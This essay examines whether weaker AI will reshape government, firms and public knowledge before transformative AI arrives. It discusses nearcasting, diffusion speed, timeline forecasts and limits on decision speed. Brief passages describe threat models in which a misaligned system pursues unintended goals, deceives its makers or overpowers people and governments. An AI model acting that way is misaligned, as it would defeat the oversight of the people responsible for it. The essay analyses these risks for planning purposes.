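# How AI may change governments, firms and public knowledge before transformative AI arrives

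## Planning for advanced AI in a world assumed to stay the same

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It does not exist yet, but researchers, companies and funders have written many plans for its arrival, covering how to test it, when to release it, whom to warn, and what governments should do if a company loses control of it. Many of these plans share the assumption, often unstated, that governments, companies and sources of public information will still work roughly as they do now when it arrives.

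The world may not stay the same until advanced AI arrives, because weaker AI could change it. Pre-transformative AI is AI that is widely useful but not yet transformative. It includes the systems of 2026, which civil servants, intelligence analysts, managers and journalists can all use. Planning around present institutions is sensible if they change little, but if the use of AI changes how they work, a plan may depend on a ministry, or a way of informing the public, that no longer works as expected.

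Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has stated the assumption most explicitly. In 2022 he turned it into a method he called nearcasting.

### What the terms mean

The phrase "transformative AI" is itself Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. The first is the rough one above. The second is a checklist, and a system that meets any one item counts:

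- AI that could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver itself.

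Neither definition strictly implies the other, as Karnofsky admitted, and both leave room for judgement. Neither compares AI with the human mind. An AI that read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments could qualify by speeding up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if it lacked many other human abilities. Transformative AI is therefore a broader term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can.

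Readers tend to underestimate how much change the definition of transformative AI requires. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, complained that people took the term to mean a "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase that typically refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. So AI could change how every ministry in Europe is organised without counting as transformative.

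The decisive period is when people build and first use transformative AI, and choices made then are the hardest to reverse. A company that has trained a system able to do the work of the company's scientists can release it, withhold it or share it with a government. Once a thief has copied the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned), the company cannot recover them, and withholding the system no longer achieves much.

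Institutional capacity is how much work of a given quality an institution can do with the staff, money and tools it has. For example, if a safety agency has ten technical staff who can each check one company report a month properly, it has the capacity for ten reports a month. An eleventh has to wait or get a less careful reading. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher whose work Karnofsky built on, argued in an interview with Robert Wiblin that small government agencies lack the capacity to interpret evidence about AI progress fast enough, so AI companies may need to report it to the public as well.

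Decision speed is the time from noticing a problem to acting on it. If an agency spots a dangerous fault in March and orders a repair in September, its decision speed is six months. Hiring more reviewers may not shorten that by much, because five of the six months may go on consultation and waiting for a minister's signature. Decision speed matters more when events move quickly. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander feared that the world could go from "basically normal" to being controlled by a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, in a year or two. A government that needs six months for each decision could make only two to four successive decisions in that time.

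Epistemics covers how people and institutions find out what is true and decide what to believe. A minister who wants to know whether a rival state will restrict chip exports now asks officials, reads an intelligence summary and perhaps looks at the newspapers. *Design sketches* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a tool that would let anyone ask about the future as easily as they search the web, and get back probabilities as good as those of the best human forecasters. Epistemics also includes how the minister would decide whether to believe those probabilities.

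### From election now-casts to nearcasts

Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and he had grants to give, but he found it hard to say which actions would help, because a step that looks good under one theory of the future can do harm under another. For example, helping a careful company move faster may make matters worse if the main danger is a race in which everyone cuts corners, but it may be the best option if what matters most is who develops advanced AI first. Choosing requires some idea of how serious the threat is from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend), which is hard to judge when the technology may be decades away and may rest on methods nobody has invented.

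Nearcasting narrows strategic questions about transformative AI by assuming that it arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. In one version, developers build it soon, with methods like those AI companies already use.

The name comes from election forecasting. In 2016 the website FiveThirtyEight ran three models of the American presidential race, which 270toWin's *Electoral Maps Derived from FiveThirtyEight Forecasts* reproduced as maps. Two of them forecast the 8 November result, one from polls alone and the other from polls, the economy and historical data. The third, the "now-cast", estimated who would win if the election took place that day. This is easier because it doesn't require guessing what will happen in the rest of the campaign. Karnofsky thought that imagining transformative AI in the present day was "a bit much", so his version allows a little time to pass, but it similarly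 leaves out most of what could happen in between.

The comparison is limited because a now-cast uses today's polls to estimate the outcome of a familiar kind of event with a long record, while a nearcast concerns an event that has never happened and uses the present-day world only as a setting.

### Magma

Karnofsky's nearcast follows an imaginary AI company called Magma, a name he took from an earlier analysis by Cotra. Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can build transformative AI soon, say within a year. It would be something like PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), the kind of system Karnofsky centred his forecasts on in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. Magma would train it by human feedback on a wide range of tasks. To oversimplify, people repeatedly give the system a thumbs up or a thumbs down for what it does, until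 it becomes very good at earning approval.

Karnofsky also supposes that Magma can delay deploying a given system by 6 to 24 months for the sake of safety, without much worry that a competitor will deploy a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Magma might be able to wait because it has a lead in money, talent or algorithms, or because its rivals are about as cautious as it is.

Magma's main decision during the delay is whether to deploy its system. If it does, the system may turn out to have goals that nobody intended, and may act on them once it can overpower people. Karnofsky calls this action risk. Inaction risk is the danger that somebody less careful will deploy instead if Magma holds back for good. Most of his advice is about using the available months to lower both risks by testing the system, protecting its weights from theft and making agreements with other companies.

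In a follow-up, Karnofsky added a second imaginary body, an international AI agency that monitors advanced projects and can press for dangerous ones to be shut down. It could be anything from a private non-profit to a treaty-backed organisation, and its power would be mainly informal. It would have expert staff, and governments would generally follow its recommendations by default. No such agency existed in 2022, so the nearcast does not strictly match the world of that year. Karnofsky added the agency because the plan needed it, and he left existing institutions unchanged.

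### What "fairly minimal" change leaves in place

Karnofsky assumes that, apart from what the scenario specifies, changes from today's world are "fairly minimal". He spells this out mostly for technology and the economy. Developers may have found better designs for their models, but the models still learn by trial and error, and people still understand little of what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial economic effect, but it cannot yet fully automate science, has not pushed economic growth above 30% a year (very roughly ten times the present rate), and gives nobody a decisive advantage over everyone else.

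That list allows for a lot of economic change. There is no such list for institutions, so the reader has to infer what a world "otherwise relatively similar to today's" would contain. At a minimum, the following seem to stay the same.

- In government, officials draft rules, consult on them and pass them upwards at about the present pace, and a regulator can examine about as much as its present staff can read. If Magma raises an alarm, the response takes as long as it would take now.
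- In intelligence, human analysts still collect and weigh the evidence and write the assessments. A state learns about a rival's AI project roughly as early, and with roughly as much confidence, as it would today.
- In firms, people run the company. Magma has leaders who notice that transformative AI is near, argue about it and decide to wait, and its competitors have leaders with whom it can strike a deal.
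- In public information, voters and politicians learn about AI from the same kinds of sources and trust them to about the same degree. A public warning spreads, or fails to spread, as it would now.

Some of Karnofsky's advice depends on these assumptions. If Magma or the agency ever had to ask governments to suppress dangerous AI worldwide, he wanted the people asking to already know those governments well, ideally through strong, long-standing relationships. Otherwise a government might respond by rushing to deploy the most advanced AI it could. Such relationships are useful only while the same sort of officials make the decisions.

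In the nearcast, transformative AI changes the world greatly, but what comes before it changes rather little. Karnofsky thought the world might already be very unfamiliar by the time the danger of misaligned AI had passed, after several rounds in which safe systems had helped to build stronger ones.

### Karnofsky's reasons

One reason to plan for a world much like today's, even without quite expecting it, is that people can picture it. A planner can then concentrate on a few decisions with very high stakes, such as whether to deploy one powerful system. The alternative is a long series of small decisions, in which a company considers for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a model slightly more capable and slightly more dangerous than those already on sale. Karnofsky found it easier to begin with the simple case and generalise from there. The finished nearcast then serves as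 a baseline for asking which expected differences would change the advice.

He also argued that if transformative AI comes very soon, institutions will have had little time to change, so the nearcast is most likely to fit the worlds in which AI comes early. People would also have the least time to react in those worlds, so preparation by the few who were paying attention would matter most. The argument can hold even if early arrival is improbable, because it claims only that thinking ahead is more valuable if AI does come early. Its weak point is the assumption that institutions will change little if AI comes soon. Two years is not long for a civil service, but how far it can change in that time depends on how quickly it takes up AI.

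The last reason for nearcasting is that people can learn by repeating it. Someone who makes a nearcast now and another in a few years can compare the two sets of advice and see what changed. Karnofsky wrote his in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so a nearcast made in 2026 would already start from a different "today". He expected to learn more this way than by endlessly refining a picture of a world thirty years off, though he wrote that this was not a "great" or even a "good" feedback loop, just one of the few available in the field.

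He also did not claim that the results were very reliable. People are arguably bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures, and he expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. But he argued that some features of the future are much easier to predict than others. For example, one can expect average global temperatures to rise over several decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now. He put more trust in predictions about what technology will make possible than in predictions about which products people will widely use or how their lives will change. Predictions about how institutions will use AI seem to belong to the second group. That may be a good reason not to make them in detail, but assuming that institutions will stay the same is also a kind of forecast.

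### The concession about speed

Karnofsky acknowledged a tension in his scenario, in which the world has barely changed even though transformative AI is about a year away. The scenario therefore implies a fast takeoff, a very rapid change from a world like today's to a radically different one. Karnofsky expected the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite that fast, and he called this a key way reality would probably differ from his scenario.

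Karnofsky was talking about the pace of AI and its effects in general, but the point also applies to institutions. If the takeoff is slower than in the nearcast, more of the change happens while AI is still pre-transformative, and governments and firms have longer to be altered by it before the decisive period begins. Karnofsky later wrote success stories for both a relatively gradual takeoff and a more sudden one. In a similar piece, *Success without dignity*, he held a different factor constant, assuming essentially no growth in the size or influence of the communities and research fields that work on existential risk from misaligned AI. He chose this pessimistic assumption to show that humanity would have a real chance even then.

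Later planners kept the assumption, sometimes for the same cautious reason. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research asked what an AI company should do if it expected AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. One of his "conservative" assumptions was that governance would not change much. He allowed that some voluntary commitments and outside audits might become compulsory, but assumed there would be no major treaties and no bigger legislation in the United States or Britain. In his timeline, an AI can replace a top researcher in 2027, and institutions change afterwards, with billions of AIs at work throughout society, including politics and the military, by 2030. His assumption about governance is conservative if the worry is that governments won't help, but less so if they could also get worse.

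*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* borrows the company Magma and gives it less than three years to build AI better than top human experts. Its plan is for the developer and does not directly apply to governments. It does suggest that Magma might build advisory software for members of government, which would be a small departure from the assumption that government stays the same.

### The challenge

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut objected to this habit in *The first type of transformative AI?* (Forethought, December 2025). The world stays nearly unchanged in only one of the three paths they sketch. Planners default to expecting what Vaintrob calls "present reality + AGI", and if earlier AI changes the world before AGI arrives, most of their preparation could be close to worthless. The three writers suspect that the unchanged world gets too much attention because it is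 easier to visualise, a feature Karnofsky had counted in its favour.

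## Whether institutions will change before transformative AI arrives

Whether planners pay too much attention to scenarios in which institutions haven't changed depends on how soon transformative AI arrives and how long institutions take to absorb the weaker AI that already exists. A ministry that needs ten years to reorganise its work around AI will look much the same as it does now if transformative AI arrives in two years, but very different if it arrives in fifteen. People who agree that transformative AI is near can therefore still disagree about how much governments will have changed by then, because they disagree about how quickly civil servants change their habits.

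### Three paths

The three Forethought writers sketched three hypothetical paths, each with a different order of events.

On the path they call the silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. People suddenly face superintelligent AI agents (agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction), possibly with nobody in control of them. Governments and companies have changed little by then. Karnofsky's Magma operates in roughly this world.

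On the turbocharged economy path, AI systems take on larger and larger tasks, and growth speeds up in many industries. People learn by trial and error how to manage agents that are about as able as human workers. Some people become extremely rich, and large numbers lose their jobs. Research speeds up in every field but still needs human researchers, and the intelligence explosion begins only later. By then AI is a much bigger political issue than today, governments may be struggling to keep up with industry, and quite different groups may be in power. Even a regulator that refused to use AI could have new companies to regulate and a new minister to answer to.

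On the epistemics-first path, institutions change from within. People build AI into how they find information, make decisions and coordinate, until it becomes background infrastructure. It increasingly determines what they see and trust. When more capable agents arrive, people connect them to the same infrastructure. People with good systems then understand their situation better than anyone can today, while people whose assistants mislead them may understand it worse.

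The writers lean towards expecting some version of the last path, though they are more confident that the order matters than about what it will be.

The three writers are not convinced that AI will improve too fast for institutions to change first, which would make the silent path the only realistic one. They think today's systems are already close to systems that could drive important changes. They also expect AI just short of AGI to be capable enough to change a great deal, because technologies rarely improve in large jumps. And although new technology usually takes time to spread, people can adopt it suddenly once it is good enough.

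The point about jumps is weaker than it looks, because progress can be continuous and still very fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has answered other critics in the same way, noting that every spot on the face of Mount Everest is only slightly higher than the spot a millimetre away, but nobody should ski down it. The argument works only if the time between AI that can change a ministry and AI that can replace its staff is longer than the ministry takes to change, and smooth progress does not guarantee that.

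A planner could also prepare for the silent path even while thinking it unlikely, for the reason Karnofsky gave about early arrival. The writers answer that early work can also have unusual influence on the other paths, and that people who make this argument are often not well placed to help in a silent explosion.

### The brain in the basement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, described something close to the silent path in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team has some deep insights and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself, and an intelligence explosion follows within weeks or hours. Until then the AI has no large visible effect, so governments have nothing to react to. In 2017 Yudkowsky added that AGI would have no "fire alarm", meaning no event after which everyone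 would know that it was time to act and that they could do so without looking foolish.

Matthew Barnett answered this view in 2023. He thought many stories about AI risk assumed that humanity would be "inattentive", and that events had already disproved this. President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain had held a summit, Congress had held a hearing, and leading scientists had signed a public statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were tiny. Barnett expected capabilities to grow noticeably over years, and regulation to get stricter as they did. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 that included sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He worried more that governments would write bad rules in a hurry than that they would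 do nothing.

Barnett was right that people would notice AI long before it became superintelligent, and the literal basement scenario now seems very unlikely. But political attention can reverse, as it did when President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. For a planner, changes in how institutions work also matter more than attention, and a parliament can pass a strict law about AI without its committees working faster or understanding more. Barnett's evidence shows that institutions react to AI early, but it gives little indication of how soon using AI will change the way they work.

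### The case for slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case that such changes take a long time. By "normal" they meant that AI's large effects on the economy and society would take decades, as those of earlier technologies did. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

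Their argument divides progress into four stages, which Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Adoption is a person's or organisation's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the spread of the technology through society, including the changes in organisation, norms and law needed to use it fully. Later stages depend on earlier ones, and earlier ones also need feedback from real use, so a slow stage can hold up the rest. Waymo's self-driving cars, for example, have been in development for about twenty years.

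A hospital adopts an AI tool when it buys it. Diffusion also requires the hospital to rewrite its procedures and retrain its nurses, and someone has to settle who is liable when the tool is wrong. Factories faced a similar problem with electricity. Owners who only swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, the productivity gains took about forty years to appear. They came once owners had redesigned whole factories around electric power.

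Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed about fifty ways machine learning was used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Organisations had reason to be careful, because complicated models can fail in ways that tests do not reveal. The medical software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. People took up generative AI quickly, and about 40% of American adults used it in August 2024, but this came to only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

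After the release of GPT-5 in 2025, the two complained in a guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They argued that adoption feels so fast because everyone has access to AI at once and has to keep deciding whether to use it, even if they usually decide not to. People came to the internet more gradually, as computers became cheaper and connections improved.

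The guide's most important point for governments is probably its distinction between individuals learning to use a tool and organisations changing their structure. Individuals learn slowly but fairly predictably, while structural change often requires many parties to act together and may not happen at all. American air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes. When asked what the world would look like in 2027, the two authors said it would look pretty much like 2025.

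Narayanan and Kapoor's position supports nearcasting only in part. They expect institutions to change slowly, and they expect AI's transformation of society to be slow because it has to pass through those institutions. By the time AI had changed civilisation as much as the industrial revolution did, it would have changed government too. Slow diffusion supports nearcasting's assumption of a world much like today's only if some AI can be transformative without first diffusing, for instance because it improves itself inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, since many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design does not remove them. But they acknowledged in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved.

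### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor most about self-improvement, which it expected to begin within two to ten years and to make AI capable enough to overcome the obstacles they described. It also disputed that AI would spread slowly, arguing that they had looked only at the most cautious users, whereas the most aggressive ones would determine how fast it spread. Hospitals that spend months choosing a sepsis tool are a poor guide to how fast a technology will spread when any doctor can open it on a phone. One study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another that use among legal professionals had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. These professionals had mostly not waited for their institutions. They could consult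 an AI model as a lawyer consults a paralegal, without installing software or taking a training course.

On this view, hours of use are also a poor measure of a technology's importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and a political adviser could get the numbers for a whole tariff policy from an AI model in one session.

The two sides partly disagree about checkable facts. Narayanan and Kapoor countered the 76% figure with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Both figures may be accurate, because "used for clinical decisions" can cover much more than a second opinion. Neither shows how often doctors changed a treatment as a result. All these numbers are from 2025 or earlier and probably understate present use, but they suggest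 that people can take up AI long before their employers reorganise. For example, AI might draft half of what a minister reads before the ministry's organisation chart changes.

The AI Futures Project cared most about three groups of adopters: the AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies that use AI to do AI research shorten the time before transformative AI arrives, while officials and officers who use it shorten the time their institutions take to change. If only the companies take up AI quickly, the result is close to the silent path. If governments do too, they may already work differently when transformative AI arrives, even if it arrives soon. The Project had some evidence of quick uptake in government, including a survey in which about half of government employees used AI at least several times a week, but that is evidence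 of adoption rather than diffusion.

The two camps later looked for agreement in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025). Kapoor and his co-authors expected AI's overall economic effect to be comparable to that of the internet, even while AI systems still failed at some routine tasks. The internet changed newspapers, political campaigns and the work of most offices, though it did not transform civilisation in the sense meant here.

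By November 2026, the slow-diffusion side had shifted its emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research and plan to measure progress towards it, although they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace more than capability will.

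Kapoor and colleagues now press harder for institutions to change. They criticise both people who treat existing organisations and professions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. In medicine, for example, sceptics often point out that clinical trials will still take years even if AI finds new drugs faster. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether regulators could make that testing faster. If regulators could, the time institutions take to absorb AI would be partly a matter of choice.

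There may still be a limit to how much institutions can change. Henry Farrell and Cosma Rohilla Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AGI would not necessarily lead to a bureaucracy without people.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows how the two durations interact. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the reluctant remain. The logistic function is the usual way to draw such a curve:

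share = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t50)))

Here t is time in years, t50 is when the share reaches one half, and k sets the steepness. D, the number of years the share takes to go from 10% to 90%, is easier to think about than k. On a logistic curve, the odds (the share that has changed divided by the share that has not) grow by a constant percentage each year. At 10% the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90% they are 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.39, so k = 4.39/D.

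The share is the proportion of government offices in "deep use", meaning that they have reorganised their work around AI rather than just bought it. Nobody has measured this share. The 20% used for the end of 2026 and both values of D are illustrative assumptions.

| | After 1 year (2027) | After 2 years (2028) | After 9 years (2035) | After 14 years (2040) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 8 years | 30% | 43% | 97% | over 99% |
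| D = 20 years | 24% | 28% | 64% | 84% |

At either speed of diffusion, most offices still work in the old way if transformative AI arrives in 2028, and most have changed if it arrives in 2035. Over this range, the arrival date matters more than the speed of diffusion, which is slightly surprising because much of the argument has been about diffusion.

But the result depends on the starting point. If only 5% of offices use AI deeply today, the share rises to 14% in 2028 and 88% in 2035 for D = 8, and to 8% and 28% for D = 20. So someone who thinks offices make only shallow use of AI today and that diffusion is slow can reasonably expect most offices to have changed little even after nine years.

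The curve also assumes a steady pace and a ceiling of 100%. Better AI might speed up diffusion, while a scandal or a new law might stop it for years. Institutions can also differ widely from the average. An AI company that starts from the same 20% with a D of two years reaches 95% by the end of 2028, when the slow ministry is at 28%. And an office that has changed to use AI deeply could make worse decisions than it did before.

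### 2028 or 2035

The philosopher Toby Ord compared the same two dates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). If transformative AI arrives in 2028, he expects much to be familiar, including the leading companies, the main technologies and probably the US president. His best guess is that it would happen because a company recklessly started a cycle of AI improving AI.

In 2035 the United States will be in the presidential term after next. AI might have changed as much over the next nine years as it did over the last nine, which began before large language models existed. A financial bubble might have burst and brought down some of today's leading companies. American export controls might have backfired by giving China a strong reason, and thirteen years, to build its own chip industry. China might have invaded Taiwan, which makes most of the West's advanced chips. Unemployment might be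 above 10%, and the public might have strong feelings about AI. People who warn about AI could have lost influence because the transformation they talked about had still not happened.

Only some of these changes come from AI. A war over Taiwan or an ordinary election would alter the institutions that a plan depends on even if no official used AI. The calculation above leaves out changes that AI doesn't cause, so it probably understates how different institutions would be by 2035.

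Ord does not think anyone should choose between the two dates. He recommends "broad timelines", a wide spread of probability over many years, because well-informed experts disagree and because many of them are individually very unsure. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a prominent believer in early arrival. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its having arrived by then. His median (the year by which he thought arrival as likely as not) was 2030, and he left a one-in-ten chance that it would come after 2050. Spread over American presidential terms, his forecast gave:

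- 28% for the present term, which ends in January 2029
- 35% for the next term
- 13% for the term after that
- 24% for some later time.

On those odds, the AI has a 63% chance of arriving before January 2033. In the calculation, about 48% of offices would have reached deep use by then at the slower speed, and about 87% at the faster one. So even a forecaster with short timelines gave substantial probability to institutions having time to change.

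Ord's own forecast is broader still, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

### The forecasts of late 2026

Many forecasters have since moved to earlier dates, mainly because of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

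Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new AI Futures Project forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI would pass Karnofsky's test for transformative AI if it cost roughly as much as human labour. The superhuman researcher would come earlier and could well mark the start of the decisive period.

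Other forecasters moved in the same direction:

- The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected it by 2030, and possibly in 2027.
- Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence strong enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slowed down, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.
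- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz himself was a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

These forecasts have been unstable. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, moved Kokotajlo's median date for a fully automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by the same three, moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance of a date after October 2070. Less than three months later, they calculated that METR's findings implied that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Their most aggressive forecast in August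 had put the chance of that at less than 4%. Because the model was so wrong about November, its forecasts for 2027 may also be wrong, in either direction.

The evidence from Anthropic also has gaps. Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the tests are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Most of the tests have clear right answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

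Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people have revised their views too quickly. His most relevant objection is that faster AI research does not by itself produce an AI that is good at everything else. Other fields may need data that only the outside world can supply, and METR's findings do not bear on that. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up. If he is right about outside data, AI could do most AI research for several years before it can run a hospital or a ministry. Pre-transformative AI would improve a lot in those years, and institutions would have time to absorb some of it.

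Experts disagree less than they did about when transformative AI will arrive, but their forecasts still span most of the range that matters. Patel hosted a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who has long expected slower progress. According to Patel's summary, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In the calculation, 24–30% of offices are in deep use if transformative AI arrives at the end of 2027, and 84% or more are if it arrives in 2040.

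The AI Futures forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, although Lifland and his colleagues want governments and companies to do so. A pause on the most advanced models would postpone transformative AI but need not stop anyone from using existing models. If it delayed arrival from the end of 2027 to the end of 2030, the share of offices in deep use would by then reach 38% at the slower speed and 69% at the faster one. The people who secured the pause would then have to plan for institutions that had changed during it.

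## How AI changes the speed and capacity of decisions

An office that has reorganised around AI can probably handle more work, but it may not reach any single decision much sooner. Institutional decisions go through several stages, and AI shortens some far more than others.

### The stages of a decision

Suppose a medicines regulator has to decide whether to restrict a heart drug that may be causing strokes. The decision has roughly seven stages.

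1. Noticing. AI can read every report that doctors send in and pick out a cluster of strokes that a human reader might have missed for months. It can't find strokes that nobody reported, and a rare side effect takes time to show up however closely anyone watches.
2. Analysis. Staff search the literature, compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not, and estimate how many people would suffer without it. AI can cut weeks of this to days if the data exist. If the question needs a new trial, the trial takes as long as it takes.
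3. Drafting. AI can write the order, the letter to doctors and the legal justification in an afternoon. Apart from checking, little keeps this stage slow.
4. Consultation. The law may give the manufacturer and the public a fixed number of weeks to respond. AI can sort and summarise the responses, but the weeks still have to pass. If the finance ministry objects to paying for a more expensive substitute, AI can suggest compromises, but somebody has to give way.
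5. Authorisation. A minister or senior official signs the order and answers for it. Signing takes a minute, but the file may wait a month for the right committee to meet.
6. Execution. Pharmacies clear their shelves, doctors call patients in, and factories make more of the substitute. AI helps with the scheduling and much less with the manufacturing.
7. Review. The regulator checks whether strokes have fallen, and the manufacturer may go to court. AI can watch the data as they arrive, but the effects take months to appear and courts keep their own calendars.

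In practice the stages overlap, and a strong objection during consultation can send a proposal back to analysis. Some decisions also skip stages. A commander's response to a missile attack involves no public consultation, so AI could speed up a much larger share of that decision.

Decision speed doesn't include the time before anyone notices the problem. If AI spots the strokes three months earlier, patients benefit a great deal even though the regulator decides no faster.

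### The limit on partial acceleration

A simple formula gives the effect of speeding up only some stages. Let p be the share of the total time that AI can shorten, and let s be how many times faster that share becomes. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as before, while the accelerated share now takes p/s. The whole decision therefore becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits how much extra processors can speed it up.

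Suppose the regulator's decision takes 100 days, of which analysis and drafting take 60. If AI makes those two stages ten times faster, p is 0.6 and s is 10. The 60 days shrink to 6 and the other 40 don't change, so the decision takes 46 days, about 2.2 times faster than before. If AI made the two stages a hundred times faster, the decision would take 40.6 days, and no further speedup of those stages could bring it below 40.

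Doing the paperwork a hundred times faster instead of ten times faster saves little more than five days. The government would save more by cutting ten days from the consultation. So once AI does the paperwork quickly, further time savings have to come mostly from changing procedures. When Kapoor and colleagues asked whether regulators could make drug testing faster, they were asking about the equivalent of these 40 days. But some of the delay serves a purpose, because consultation may be how the regulator learns that rural hospitals have no substitute drug.

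The formula also leaves out the extra work that working faster can create. Staff have to check what the AI wrote, and a hurried draft that fails in consultation may need a second round. But staff could also use AI to prepare three versions of the order in advance and avoid a second round.

### More cases, but not sooner

AI can raise an office's capacity much more than its speed. If an official spends 60 working days on the analysis and drafting for each file, they can finish four files in a year of 240 working days. If AI makes that work ten times faster, each file takes 6 days of work and the official can finish 40. But if each file also spends 40 working days waiting on steps that AI doesn't shorten, the total time per decision falls only from 100 days to 46, which is about 2.2 times faster. Where the law fixes the whole timetable, decisions come no sooner. A planning office that must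 leave every application open to objections for eight weeks can use AI to handle five times as many applications at once, but each still takes at least eight weeks.

The extra files then go to the next stage. Ten such officials together used to send their minister 40 files a year and now send 400, more than one every working day. The minister can let the files pile up, delegate the signing, or read each one less carefully.

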